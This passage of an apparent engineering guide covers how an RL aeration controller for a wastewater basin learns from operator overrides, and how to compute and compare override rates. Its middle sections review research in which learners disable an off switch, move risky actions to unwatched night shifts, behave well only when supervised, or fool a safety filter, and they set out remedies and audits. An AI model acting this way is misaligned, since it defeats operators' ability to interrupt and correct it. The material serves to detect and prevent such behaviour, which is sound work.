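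Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, studied this problem with people supervising simulated cars. Treating all 30 steps before a takeover as bad worked poorly, probably because the window contained good actions as well as bad ones. They asked the expert to rate afterwards how late each takeover had been, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash that had already happened or that the expert couldn't prevent. Their method then learns a cost c(s,a) for each action by comparing stretches of driving:

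P(stretch A is worse than stretch B) = exp(Σc over A) / (exp(Σc over A) + exp(Σc over B))

Of two stretches, the one that ended in a takeover should have the higher total penalty, provided the expert was at least as tolerant during it as during the other. Actions that are also common in uneventful stretches end up with a low penalty. On the basin, many afternoons without an override would include a proposal of 2.0 under high load, but few would include 0.9 under the same load.

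On a simulated highway, 34% of the resulting controller's runs ended in a crash or another serious error such as leaving the road, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger, which copies corrections, and 100% for Expert Intervention Learning, which assumes that trouble starts shortly before a takeover. The advantage was much smaller at a roundabout and an intersection. It also depended on accurate ratings. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the level of delay the expert reported with the level they had asked for, highway failures rose from 34% to 58%.

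The highway test used more than 2,200 takeovers. At 25 a year, the basin would need almost 90 years to collect that many, but an engineer can assign the blame for so few by hand. When the operator returns control, the control screen could prompt them to enter when the trouble began. In the example, the engineer would then divide the 500 euros among the seven proposals of 0.9 from 13:00 to 13:30 and assign none to the later ones.

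If ammonia stays under the limit because an operator stepped in, the controller shouldn't get credit for its earlier low setpoints. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026), which deals with robots, assigns the outcome of an attempt only to the part after the last intervention. On the basin, this would still credit the controller with some of the operator's work, because the extra air affects ammonia for hours after control returns. If the log marks a takeover as the end of a run, the controller can also learn to avoid takeovers, even without a penalty.

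### Overrides that should carry no penalty

Many overrides have nothing to do with the controller's choices. Suppose a technician puts the oxygen loop in manual every week to calibrate the probe. Technicians prefer to do this on quiet, dry mornings, when the controller usually proposes low setpoints. If each calibration counted as a penalty, the learner would get 52 examples a year of a low setpoint followed by a penalty, about twice as many as the 25 real objections. The penalties would leave the ranking of setpoints unchanged if calibrations were equally likely at every setpoint, because all the values would then fall by the same amount.

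The reason codes in the override log allow the engineer to separate these cases:

| Reason code | Penalty | Other action |
|---|---|---|
| Too little margin | Full | Place it on the proposals that caused the problem |
| Too slow or unstable | Operator's time only | Add a cost for abrupt or sluggish moves |
| Expected load | None | Give the controller the missing information |
| Suspect sensor | None | Remove the bad readings, including those from before the override |
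| Equipment or maintenance | None | Record which equipment was unavailable |
| Practice or test | None | Keep the label in the training data |
| Controller fault | None | Repair the software |
| Unknown | Partial | Multiply λ by the share of reviewed unknowns that were real objections |

Expected loads are the least obvious entry, since 1.1 mg/L is too low when the dairy phones ahead and a penalty may seem fair. But the controller's inputs look the same as on any ordinary afternoon, so it can avoid the penalty only by aerating more every afternoon, which wastes energy when nobody phones.

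An engineer who uses RLIF without any other reward should leave the steps before a calibration out of the training data. If the engineer only removed the −1, those steps would score zero, which is the best score a step can get, and the learner would treat the proposals as ones that the operator accepted.

### Predicting takeovers with a world model

A penalty enters the value function and spreads from there to earlier steps, along with any habits of the operators who caused it. An alternative is to predict takeovers separately. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, did this with a world model, a learned model that predicts what will follow an action. Theirs has four outputs: the next state, the reward, whether the attempt will end, and the probability that a person will take over at the next step. When the controller improves its policy, it favours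 actions with a high value of

J = r̂ − α_d·d̂ − α_i·p̂ − α_u·u

where r̂ is the predicted reward, d̂ the probability that the attempt ends, p̂ the probability of a takeover, and u the model's uncertainty. The weight on takeovers, α_i, was 0.4, against 1.0 for each of the other two penalties.

Yin and colleagues used the takeover prediction to help choose actions but deliberately kept it out of the reward and the value function. They did this because a takeover reflects the operator's habits and attention as well as real danger, and because errors in predicting it would distort the estimated value of every earlier step.

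They tested the method on a robot hand with 16 joints and five tasks. Success rates were 15 to 30 percentage points higher than for a similar learner without the world model. On a drawer-pulling task, the share of steps under human control at the end of training fell from 11.3% to 1.8%. To check where the gain came from, they set α_i to zero on two of the tasks, and the controller took longer to reach the point where it rarely needed help. Each test used one training run and one operator, who knew which method was running. A more cautious operator would have produced different predictions.

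On the basin, the model would need a longer horizon and should predict the chance of an override within about three hours, because an override in the next five minutes usually results from setpoints chosen much earlier. With 25 overrides a year, it would have few examples to learn from.

Keeping the prediction separate helps when the staff change. If a new crew intervenes at 1.0 mg/L of ammonia where the old one waited for 1.5, the engineer can retrain the takeover prediction, or set α_i to zero until there are enough new examples. The controller doesn't have to relearn how air and load affect the basin.

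## Preventing a controller from learning to avoid takeover

A controller that scores worse when operators override it can improve its score by running the plant better, so that operators have less reason to step in, or by steering towards conditions in which they don't or can't. The aeration basin's controller can't reach the takeover switch, which sits outside the learning software, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends for AI agents. But its setpoints determine when the basin runs with a thin margin. The controller could, for example, save its lowest setpoints for a busy night shift that rarely overrides anything. It could learn to do this without any concept of an operator, because low setpoints would score better at night than by day.

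Whether a controller learns to avoid takeover depends largely on how its learning algorithm treats the steps where an operator replaced its action. Some common algorithms ignore overrides completely, at least in theory.

### What safe interruptibility requires

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or, for a higher reward, carry boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it back in, so it earns nothing. The shutdowns make the outdoor job look worse than it is, which gives the robot more reason to stay inside even though the outdoor job is more important.

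A learner is safely interruptible if overrides during training don't change what it finally learns to do. It ends up acting as though nobody would ever interrupt it again, so it neither seeks nor avoids takeover. Orseau and Armstrong write the policy that actually runs as a mixture:

θ·I(s)·π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ·I(s))·π(a|s)

Here π is the controller's own policy and π_INT is the policy of whoever takes over. I(s) is 1 when someone has called for an override and 0 otherwise, and θ is the probability that the system obeys. The formal definition requires that, for any pattern of overrides, θ can rise towards 1 while π still becomes optimal for the uninterrupted task.

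The definition assumes that the reward describes the task correctly, which is doubtful for the basin. Overrides are often the only sign that the reward penalizes ammonia too lightly. A learner that ignores them will not correct the penalty, so the engineer has to do that separately.

### Which learners respond to overrides

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the idea to almost any way of changing a learner's actions. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Their modified-action version adds a function

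P_A(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that the plant executes action a in state s when the controller's policy is π. Without overrides, it equals π(a|s). If operators replace every setpoint below 1.2 mg/L with 2.2, P_A moves the probability of all those low proposals to 2.2.

Q-learning looks for values that satisfy

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ·E[max Q(s′,a′) over all a′]

where R is the reward and s′ is the next state. P_A doesn't appear. Because a is the executed action, the reward and the next state are the same whoever chose it. The maximum covers every possible next action, including those an operator would block. The solution is therefore the same as for a plant with no overrides.

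Sarsa uses the value of one particular next action, a′, instead of the maximum over all actions. When an operator overrides the controller, a′ could be either the action the controller proposed or the one the operator imposed. "Virtual" Sarsa draws a′ from the controller's own policy, so it uses the proposed action. P_A is again absent from the update, and the values converge to those of Q-learning as the controller settles on its best actions.

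"Empirical" Sarsa draws a′ from P_A, so it uses the action that the plant executed. Its values therefore include the effect of later overrides, which lowers the value of states where operators usually step in. But the controller still picks the action with the highest Q(s,a), as if that action were certain to run. It learns to avoid states where overrides are likely, but not to adjust its current proposal to prevent an override. The method also requires both correct values and a policy that always picks the highest-valued action, and these requirements can conflict so that no solution exists.

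Direct reward maximisation, as in evolution strategies, tries out whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward. Anything that affects the total, including overrides, can shape the policy. The controller can therefore learn both to avoid states where operators step in and to propose actions that don't prompt an override.

The usual division into on-policy and off-policy methods doesn't predict these differences, since virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores overrides.

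In an invented example, the controller also decides when the basin treats a tank of stored wastewater. On route X, the basin treats it by day, when an operator is watching. The controller's preferred setpoint would then be worth 10, but the operator always replaces it with one worth 2. On route Y, the basin treats it at night, when nobody is watching, and the payoff is 6. Both payoffs come one step after the choice, so a discount factor of 0.9 reduces them to 90% of their value. The last column of the table adds a daytime compromise setpoint, worth 7, that the operator would accept.

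| Learner | Value of X | Value of Y | Choice | Choice with the compromise available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | 9 | 5.4 | X | X, still proposing the setpoint worth 10 |
| Empirical Sarsa | 1.8 | 5.4 | Y | Y |
| Direct reward maximisation | 1.8 | 5.4 | Y | X, proposing the compromise, for 6.3 |

Q-learning ignores overrides when it learns, so it estimates the value of route X at 9, but the controller receives only 1.8 because the operator overrides it every time. Empirical Sarsa moves the work to the night shift, when nobody will override it, even if the compromise is available during the day. This happens because it bases the value of the daytime state on what follows the proposal it rates highest in that state.

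Direct reward maximisation finds the compromise, which may be a real improvement in control, but it could also find a setpoint that only looks acceptable on the operator's screen. Langlois and Everitt cite a study by Saunders and colleagues in which a learner found ways to fool an automatic filter meant to block its bad actions.

### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested two neural-network learners in small worlds made of square cells. In the off-switch world, a simulated robot earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. On the way, it has to pass a cell where it has a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the run. It can take a slightly longer path to press a button that disables the interruption.

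A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, an off-policy method related to Q-learning, did not. But Leike and colleagues had to change Rainbow's code so that it learned from the action the robot executed ("up") instead of the one it had proposed ("left"). An engineer therefore can't rely on a supplier's description of a controller as "off-policy" without checking which of these actions it learns from.

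In the whisky world, the agent can pick up a flask of whisky worth 5 points on its way to gold worth 50. After drinking, it moves at random 90% of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. The Rainbow agent drank the whisky because its values were calculated as if it could still walk straight to the gold afterwards. A version of Rainbow with a Sarsa update learned to avoid the flask.

Langlois and Everitt ran slightly modified versions of both worlds with their own set of learners, using an evolution strategy for direct reward maximisation.

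| Learner | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

None of the algorithms behaved well in both worlds, because each either accounts for changes to its actions or doesn't. Virtual Sarsa's result is less stable than it appears in the table, since individual runs in the off-switch world switched between strategies. Another experiment in the paper showed that an agent trained by direct reward maximisation can learn to behave well only where a supervisor is checking.

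A plant can have both the off-switch problem and the whisky problem. An operator's override is like the off switch, and the controller should not learn to get around it. A blower that wears out when it runs too slowly is like the whisky. If it can no longer deliver the requested airflow, a Q-learner trained on executed actions will still plan as if full airflow were available, so it won't learn to protect the blower.

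### Where the guarantee stops

The proof for Q-learning requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state, and overrides prevent this. In the X and Y example, the operator always replaces the preferred setpoint, so the controller never observes that that setpoint is worth 10. If all the controller's values start at zero, the highest daytime value it can learn is the 2 from the operator's setpoint. Q-learning then picks route Y, as empirical Sarsa does.

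Orseau and Armstrong avoid this by keeping θ below 1, so that the system sometimes ignores an override. In one of their schedules, θ = 1 − c/ln(t), where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1, the basin's system would still ignore the override in about 9% of overridden steps after a year. During the 42 steps of override no. 318, it would apply the controller's own setpoint about four times. A smaller c would reduce that number but also slow the collection of the missing evidence.

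*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) points out that such slow schedules are designed for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that θ could rise faster in practice. Even so, a plant shouldn't ignore its operators at random. Supervised trials of low setpoints can provide the same evidence more safely.

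The proof also covers only learners that keep a separate value for each state and action in a table. A neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so training on overridden hours can change its estimates for other hours. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a network may overfit to the states that interruptions push it into. Rainbow's result is encouraging, but it comes from a grid of at most ten by ten cells.

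Many programs speed up training by adding up the rewards of several steps before relying on an estimated value, but this can bring back the controller's response to overrides. Leike and colleagues turned this off in Rainbow because the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky when it used three-step sums. On the basin, a three-step sum for the 14:00 proposal would include rewards from ten minutes of the operator's aeration.

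Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust the policy directly, without choosing actions from a table of values, can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested a basic method of this kind, REINFORCE, and found that it behaved differently from all the other learners they tested.

Explicitly penalizing overrides restores the controller's incentive to avoid takeover, even under Q-learning. If the engineer subtracts 5 from the reward for the step before each override, route X is worth 9 − 5 = 4, and the controller picks Y. Any penalty above 3.6 has the same effect. This problem adds to the under-specification that Pronovost and colleagues found in learners trained only to avoid interventions.

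In another of Leike and colleagues' worlds, a robot loses 30 points for taking a shortcut if a supervisor is present, and nothing otherwise. The supervisor is present in half the runs, and the robot's inputs include whether the supervisor is there. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. Off-policy learning did not prevent this, because the supervisor changed the robot's reward and not its action.

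### Remedies and what they cost

Sarsa can be corrected by changing which next action its update uses. When the operator replaces the controller's proposed 1.1 mg/L with 2.2 at 14:05, the update for the 14:00 choice should use the estimated value of choosing 1.1. Orseau and Armstrong call this Safe Sarsa and prove that it has the same guarantee as Q-learning. Safe Sarsa requires a log of proposed actions, which old plant records usually lack. It also relies on an estimate for 1.1 that the override prevented anyone from checking.

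The engineer should score steps under manual control by their actual energy cost and ammonia penalty. Because the basin's rewards are negative, scoring these steps as zero favors takeovers, as does treating a takeover as the end of a run. If an ordinary step has a reward of −1 and γ is 0.99, scoring 42 manual steps as zero raises the discounted return by about 34.

When rewards are positive, ending the run at a takeover gives the controller a reason to avoid takeovers. Riedl and Harrison (2017) explain in *Enter the Matrix* that the controller loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards. They also consider adding a compensating reward, but its exact size is hard to calculate. If it is too small, the controller still has a reason to avoid takeovers, and if it is too large, takeovers become attractive.

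The controller also shouldn't get credit for a storm that the operator handled. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes TORL-VLA, a robot-learning method designed to prevent this.

Riedl and Harrison's own solution is virtualisation. When a person presses the stop button, the software disconnects the learner from the real machine and connects it to a simulation, where it continues its task and keeps collecting reward. When the person releases the button, a frozen copy of the learner steers the real machine back to a state with the highest reward seen so far. After that, the software reconnects the learner to the real machine, and the learner keeps what it learned in the simulation.

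Researchers tested virtualisation in a gridworld where a robot earned 10 points for each step in one particular cell, and a simulated person sometimes pressed a button to take control and steered it away. An ordinary Q-learner learned to walk to the button, disable it and return to the rewarded cell. With virtualisation, the robot left the button alone. When the researchers removed the frozen copy and moved the button closer, the robot disabled it every time.

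The Q-learner's behaviour seems to contradict Orseau and Armstrong's proof, probably because the robot treated the person's steering as something that happened to it instead of recording each move as an executed action. The proof doesn't cover a learner that keeps its records that way.

Virtualisation would be risky on the basin. While the operator held oxygen at 2.2 mg/L, the controller would continue at 1.1 mg/L in a simulator and learn from the ammonia predicted there. But the wastewater simulator mentioned earlier didn't consistently show ammonium falling when oxygen rose. Riedl and Harrison add that a simulation that makes the task easier than it really is could teach the learner to seek interruptions.

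Any override penalty in the reward should apply equally whether or not anyone is watching. Hiding the staffing schedule from the controller isn't enough, because the controller needs the time of day to anticipate load, and the time of day gives much the same information as the schedule. Leike and colleagues suggest randomised inspections. On the basin, an operator could review one unwatched night in ten, chosen at random, and mark the proposals they would have overridden. If each mark carries ten times the usual penalty, low setpoints will on average be penalised as much at night as by day. The review takes staff time, and judgements made the next morning will differ somewhat from those made on shift.

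The controller should plan around equipment limits, but not around operators' objections. The engineer can add the blower's condition to the controller's inputs and restrict the maximum in the Q-learning update to airflows that the blower can deliver. States with a worn blower then lose value, which gives the controller an incentive to avoid causing the wear. Similarly, Langlois and Everitt say that Q-learning would avoid the whisky if the designer treated the random moves as part of the world instead of as changes to the robot's actions.

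If a technician will put the oxygen loop in manual at 10:00, the controller shouldn't try to prevent it, but lowering ammonia beforehand would be useful. Orseau and Armstrong leave the case of planned takeovers open and suggest that it may need a completely different solution. In the meantime, the engineer can write an ordinary rule that raises the setpoint before scheduled work.

### Plants with several learners

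Two learners that are each safely interruptible alone can still learn to avoid takeover when they operate together. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, and Adam can no longer brake safely when he needs to.

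This happens because each car learns only about its own actions and treats the other car's interruptions as part of its environment. Suppose a second learner controlled the pumps that return sludge to the basin. If operators often raised the oxygen setpoint when the pumps ran slowly, the pump learner would associate slow pumping with low ammonia and learn to rely on the operators' aeration.

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that Q-learners avoid this problem if each one records the actions of all the others. Each learner then needs a much larger table, since ten setpoints and ten pump speeds make 100 combinations. If the learners can't observe each other's actions, each one can instead receive a signal whenever any of them is interrupted, and leave those steps out of its training.

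Leaving steps out is safe only if the decision to interrupt depends solely on the current state and actions. Deleting steps based on their outcomes would bias the data. If an engineer removed only the overrides in which ammonia rose, the learners would learn that ammonia never rises from those states. An operator who acts on a phone call from the dairy also violates the condition, because the call contains information about the next state that the learners don't receive.

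### Checks an auditor can run

An auditor can first test the update code on a single invented step in which the controller proposed 1.1 mg/L and the plant executed 2.2. The update should change the value of the executed action, 2.2. The auditor then changes only the executed action on the following step. If the update for the earlier step changes, the learner is responding to overrides. Running the supplier's algorithm on the X and Y example or the off-switch world takes only slightly more effort. Leike and colleagues regard such worlds as minimal checks, which can reveal a problem but can't prove that there is none.

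In the main test, the auditor trains the controller in a simulator with takeover enabled and with it disabled, several times each with different random seeds, and compares the results. Retraining is necessary because a finished controller's policy is frozen and doesn't adapt when takeover is switched off. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as, roughly, a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. For most reinforcement learning, the paper applies this definition to the training process, not to the policy it produces.

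The invented results below are for three trained controllers run with the same simulated operators. The middle columns give the share of high-load steps on which each controller proposed less than 1.2 mg/L.

| Controller | Operator watching | Nobody watching | Overrides a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with takeover disabled | 20% | 20% | 40 |
| Trained with takeover enabled, version A | 5% | 5% | 10 |
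| Trained with takeover enabled, version B | 5% | 30% | 10 |

Version A of the controller has learned to keep a wider margin at all times, while version B has moved its low setpoints to the hours when nobody is watching. Operators override both the same number of times, so the auditor can tell them apart only by looking at the unwatched hours. Simulated operators need to miss things in the same patterns as real ones, such as when several alarms sound at once, because version B would have nothing to exploit if the simulated operators were always watching.

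On the real plant, the auditor can compare the controller's proposals on well-staffed and thinly staffed shifts at the same load, temperature and ammonia level. Unannounced supervision on randomly chosen nights is another check, as long as nothing in the controller's inputs shows that someone is there.

A controller with memory can also behave differently after a takeover without having learned to avoid one. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated drones whose controllers summarise past observations in an internal memory. After an override, that memory reflected manoeuvres someone else had chosen, and the risk of collision rose once the controller resumed control. The best redesign gave the network information about the interruption and reduced these collisions by 74%. An auditor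 can separate this effect from learned avoidance by running the same trained controller through the same storm with and without a takeover, then comparing its proposals after control returns.

None of these studies reports a controller that learned to avoid takeover in a working plant. Their evidence comes from proofs, gridworlds and simulators. With only 25 overrides a year, the basin's controller would have few examples from which to learn an elaborate way of avoiding them. It could more easily learn a simple pattern such as "low setpoints are safe at night", and an engineer who looked only at the number of overrides would mistake the resulting fall for better control.

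## Calculating time in automatic and override rates

Eighteen overrides in a week could be many or few, depending on how long the controller was running and how many overrides were objections to its proposals. Engineers therefore divide the counts by time, and the rate depends heavily on which hours they include.

The example below is an invented week from the aeration controller's first months, when operators step in far more often than the 25 times a year used in earlier examples. The week has 2,016 five-minute steps. The controller could not run during 216 of them because of a blower repair and probe calibrations, which leaves 1,800 eligible steps. It was in control for 1,530 of these, or 127.5 hours, and operators overrode it for the other 270.

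| Measure | Formula | Invented week |
|---|---|---|
| Time in automatic | Steps in control ÷ eligible steps | 1,530 ÷ 1,800 = 85% |
| Override rate | Overrides ÷ hours in control | 18 ÷ 127.5 = one per 7.1 hours |
| Mean duration | Hours under override ÷ overrides | 22.5 ÷ 18 = 1.25 hours |
| Share of time at a clamp | Steps in control with the proposal at or beyond a clamp ÷ steps in control | 153 ÷ 1,530 = 10% |
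| Setpoint changes per shift | Setpoints that operators entered ÷ shifts | 42 ÷ 21 = 2 |

AIChE calculates time in automatic by scoring each sample 1 if the loop is in use and 0 if it is in manual or only tracking another loop, then averaging the scores. It rates a result above 90% as good, 50 to 90% as non-optimal and anything lower as poor.

According to the reason codes, only eight of the 18 overrides were disagreements with the controller, or one per 16 hours. If three of the other ten are coded "unknown", there could have been as many as 11 disagreements, or one per 11.6 hours. The engineer should report both figures.

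A single long override can distort the mean duration, so the median is worth reporting too. If one of the 18 overrides lasted three and a half hours, the other 17 averaged only 67 minutes.

The count of setpoint changes has to exclude those made by the controller, which can change the setpoint 288 times a day. Published counts may also use a different unit. Control Station's *When Operators Become the Controller* (2026) defines an operator intervention as a mode switch, a setpoint change in automatic or a change of output in manual. If each of the 18 overrides involved one switch out of cascade and one back, and nobody changed the output in manual, the same week contains 78 interventions, made up of 36 mode switches and 42 setpoint changes.

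### Which hours to count

Dividing by all 2,016 steps would put time in automatic at 76% instead of 85%, because the blower repair would count as time out of automatic. The error can be much larger for equipment that runs only occasionally. Desborough and Miller, in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, give the example of a bypass flow controller that a plant uses only during start-up. If start-up takes two hours a week and the loop is in automatic throughout, its time in automatic is 100% of eligible time but about 1% of all time.

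The engineer should write the eligibility rules before looking at the results. Suppose someone decides afterwards that a storm was "abnormal operation" and removes 120 of the 270 overridden steps. Time in automatic then rises to 1,530 ÷ 1,680, or 91%, which AIChE would rate as good, although the controller's behavior has not changed. Steps lost to crashes of the learning software should also stay in the denominator, because the measure should count them as failures.

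After an override, the setpoint may take ten steps to ramp back to the controller's proposal. The table includes those steps in time in automatic. If all 18 overrides ended with such a ramp, excluding the ramp steps would lower time in automatic from 85% to 75%. Either rule is reasonable, but switching rules between two reports would create a false trend.

Unlike time in automatic, the override rate should be calculated per hour in control, because an operator cannot override a controller that is already off. Suppose an operator switches the controller off two hours into Monday and leaves it off all week. That is one override in 168 calendar hours, which looks excellent, but one in only two hours of control. Time in automatic would be close to 1%, so the two measures should be reported together.

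### Whether a fall from 18 to 12 is a real change

In the following week, operators override the controller 12 times in another 127.5 hours of control. The override rate is a third lower than in the previous week, but the drop could easily be due to chance.

The usual model for such counts is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that overrides occur independently at a constant average rate. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004), in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means*, describe the standard exact test, which dates from 1940. If the underlying rate did not change, each of the 30 overrides was equally likely to fall in either week, like 30 tosses of a fair coin. The test calculates how often such tosses split at least as unevenly as 18 to 12:

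p = 2 · P(X ≥ 18) = 0.36, where X ~ Binomial(30, ½)

If the controller had not changed, a difference at least this large would occur 36% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 70% to a rise of about 46%. The second week would have needed seven or fewer overrides for p to fall below 0.05.

Krishnamoorthy and Thomson show that this test is conservative and propose a more sensitive one. For counts of two and six, their test gives a p-value of 0.17, compared with 0.29 from the standard test. Using their test would not change the conclusion here, since even a simple normal approximation gives 0.27.

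If the hours in control differ between the two weeks and the override rate is constant, the chance that an override falls in the first week is that week's share of the total hours. Suppose the controller ran for only 85 hours in the second week, which gives the first week 60% of the hours. The expected number of overrides in the first week is then 60% of 30, or 18, which matches the recorded count. The count fell by a third in the second week only because the hours did, and the rate is still one per 7.1 hours.

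Fay's (2026) guide to *exactci*, a package for the statistical software R, shows how to run the test with unequal hours. The result can then depend on the definition of a two-sided p-value. In one example, the same data give 0.042 under one definition and 0.061 under another, so the engineer should choose a definition before seeing the counts.

Krishnamoorthy and Thomson tabulate the data needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of a third in the override rate, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The standard test needs enough time for about 99 overrides at the old rate, both before and after the change. At 18 overrides a week, that is five and a half weeks on each side. The two-sided test used above would need about seven.

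*Sample Sizes to Compare Two Poisson Rates* (Peña, 2012) reaches a similar answer for tumour counts in mice. Its two methods require about 61 or 90 events in the quieter period, which would take about five or seven and a half weeks at 12 events a week. Collecting 90 events guarantees the 80% chance, while collecting 61 only comes close to it.

If the plant counts only disagreements, at eight a week, the wait grows to about 12 weeks before and after a change. Once the controller has settled and overrides have fallen to 25 a year, the wait is four years before and after. The equipment and crew will have changed by then, so a plant with few overrides can't use their rate to detect moderate improvements.

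Even these waits are too short if overrides cluster, because the Poisson model then understates how much the counts vary by chance. One storm might produce six of the week's 18 overrides. If the variance of the weekly counts is twice their mean, the wait roughly doubles. The engineer can reduce the problem by counting all overrides from the same storm as one episode or by using a model that allows for the extra variation.

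### How other plants compare

The most familiar figure is that 30% of control loops run in manual. Nash (2020), in *Aggregated PID data provides process manufacturers with new insights*, traces it to a 1993 article by David Ender, president of Techmation. Ender based it on projects at hundreds of plants, but Nash calls the findings anecdotal because they predate the tools for analysing large numbers of loops. A Siemens brochure still gives the share as about one third, citing only unnamed "study results".

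Desborough and Miller, of the control-system supplier Honeywell, presented better evidence at a 2001 conference. Of 26,000 PID controllers from many industries, they classified 36% as "open loop", meaning that for more than 30% of the data the loop was in manual or its output was stuck at a limit. Some of these loops, such as the start-up bypass, were correctly off.

Newer figures from Nash's company, Control Station, are lower. In data from 116 plants, 14% of loops spent most of their time outside their normal mode, and another 5% were occasionally outside it. The fall from 36% to 14% overstates the improvement because the definitions differ. A loop in manual 40% of the time counts towards Honeywell's 36% but not towards Control Station's 14%. These plants had also bought software to monitor their loops, so they probably take more care of them than most plants do.

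The best-known benchmark for how often operators intervene also comes from a vendor. Yokogawa's *Enhancing Automation Performance Reduces Operator Stress* describes a troubled German chemical plant, ISP Marl, where each operator switched loops between automatic and manual about 65 times a day in spring 2013. The mean for comparable plants was about 40, and the best quarter had 10 or fewer. Yokogawa selected the comparison plants from about 500 anonymous records and used the results to promote its improvement service.

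The 36 mode switches in the invented week average about five a day, but they come from a single loop, while Yokogawa's figures cover all the loops an operator handles. At ISP Marl, a handful of loops caused between a quarter and a third of all interventions. A plant-wide average can therefore look acceptable while operators are constantly correcting one controller.

Independent surveys of water treatment report whether plants have automatic control, but not how many hours they use it. Cornelissen, Van Dyck and colleagues (2018), in *Application of online instrumentation in industrial wastewater treatment plants*, visited 90 industrial sites in Flanders. Of the 112 oxygen sensors at these sites, 96% were used for automatic control and three for manual control. Only five ammonium analysers measured the biological tanks, and two of those were used to control aeration automatically.

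An older survey by Haimi, Mulas and Vahala, *Process automation in Wastewater Treatment Plants* (2010), found a similar pattern in Finnish municipal plants. Most of the 24 plants controlled aeration with several oxygen measurements along the basin, and only one also used automatic ammonium measurements.

These results are hard to reconcile with the estimate cited earlier that nearly half of wastewater facilities run in manual, unless practice varies greatly between countries or many installed loops are switched off. Neither survey can show which explanation is right, so a utility's own past record is a better benchmark than any of these figures.

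### Controllers that are on but do nothing

A controller can have a high time in automatic and no overrides, yet have almost no effect on the plant. In *Switching off*, Boder describes an oil refinery's catalytic cracker where an optimiser supervised several multivariable controllers, each of which adjusted many flows, temperatures and pressures together. Over time, the operators had clamped nearly all the limits, until the optimiser had nothing left to adjust. Boder, a consultant with 39 years' experience, calls this the most common problem he has seen with such controllers.

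Desborough and Miller report that as many as 30% of model predictive controllers, which use a model of the plant to choose several settings at once, were inoperative. Operators had made a similar number ineffective by tightening the controllers' limits. Measuring only whether the controllers were on would have missed this second group.

Kozub (2002), in *Controller Performance Monitoring and Diagnosis. Industrial Perspective*, warns that some plants report a controller as running no matter how many of its variables are inactive. He recommends measuring the share of time that each variable is away from its limits and so free to move. In two weeks of data from an industrial controller with ten adjustable variables, only four or five were free for a significant share of the time.

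An optimising controller often pushes a variable to its limit because that is the cheapest way to run the plant, so time at a limit isn't always a fault. The engineer has to check who set the limit and whether the plant still needs it.

Suppose an operator set a floor of 1.5 mg/L for the basin the week before and forgot it. The controller is again in control for 1,530 steps, but in 1,071 of them its proposal is at or below the floor. Time in automatic stays at 85%, and the clamp adds nothing to this week's override count because the operator set it earlier. It may reduce the count, since operators have no reason to override low setpoints that never reach the plant. The share of time at a clamp rises to 70%. The controller's output was unconstrained in only 459 of the 1,800 eligible steps, about a quarter.

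That measure can miss a pair of tight clamps. With a floor of 1.9 and a ceiling of 2.1 mg/L, a controller that happens to propose 2.0 is never at a clamp, but it has little more freedom than the fixed setpoint. The engineer should therefore also calculate how much of the normal range is open:

open range = (ceiling − floor) ÷ (normal ceiling − normal floor) = 0.2 ÷ 2.2 = 9%

Control Engineering's *Understanding the critical role of metrics for advanced process controls* suggests measuring how much the controller moves its variables. Movement would be close to zero on the clamped basin, so this measure would reveal the problem even without a record of the clamps. But a badly tuned controller that swings back and forth would also score highly, so a high score doesn't show that the controller is improving the process.

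Boder describes a few sites that lock most limits, leaving operators able to change only the essential ones or switch the controller off. Dissatisfied operators then have to switch it off, which forces engineers to deal with the cause. On the basin, operators would switch the controller off instead of clamping it, so the override would show up in time in automatic, which doesn't register clamps. But they would lose a mild override that keeps the controller partly useful. Clamps that expire keep that option, and the engineer can count how often operators renew each one.

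## What override rates say about operator trust

Operators may override a controller less often because they trust it more or because they are too busy to look at it. The override rate measures only what they do, so a fall in the rate is not enough to show growing trust.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a research review, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. An operator who trusts a controller expects it to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose by it. An operator who relies on a controller leaves it in charge. Trust influences reliance, but so do other things:

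- Self-confidence: operators who doubt their own manual control may leave a controller on even if they don't trust it much.
- Workload: on a busy shift, nobody may have time to take over.
- Effort: if an override takes six clicks and a written explanation, operators will make fewer of them.
- Rules: a storm procedure that requires 3.0 mg/L causes an override in every storm, whatever the crew thinks of the controller.
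- Blame: an operator who would have to answer for a violation may override a controller they trust, to be safe.
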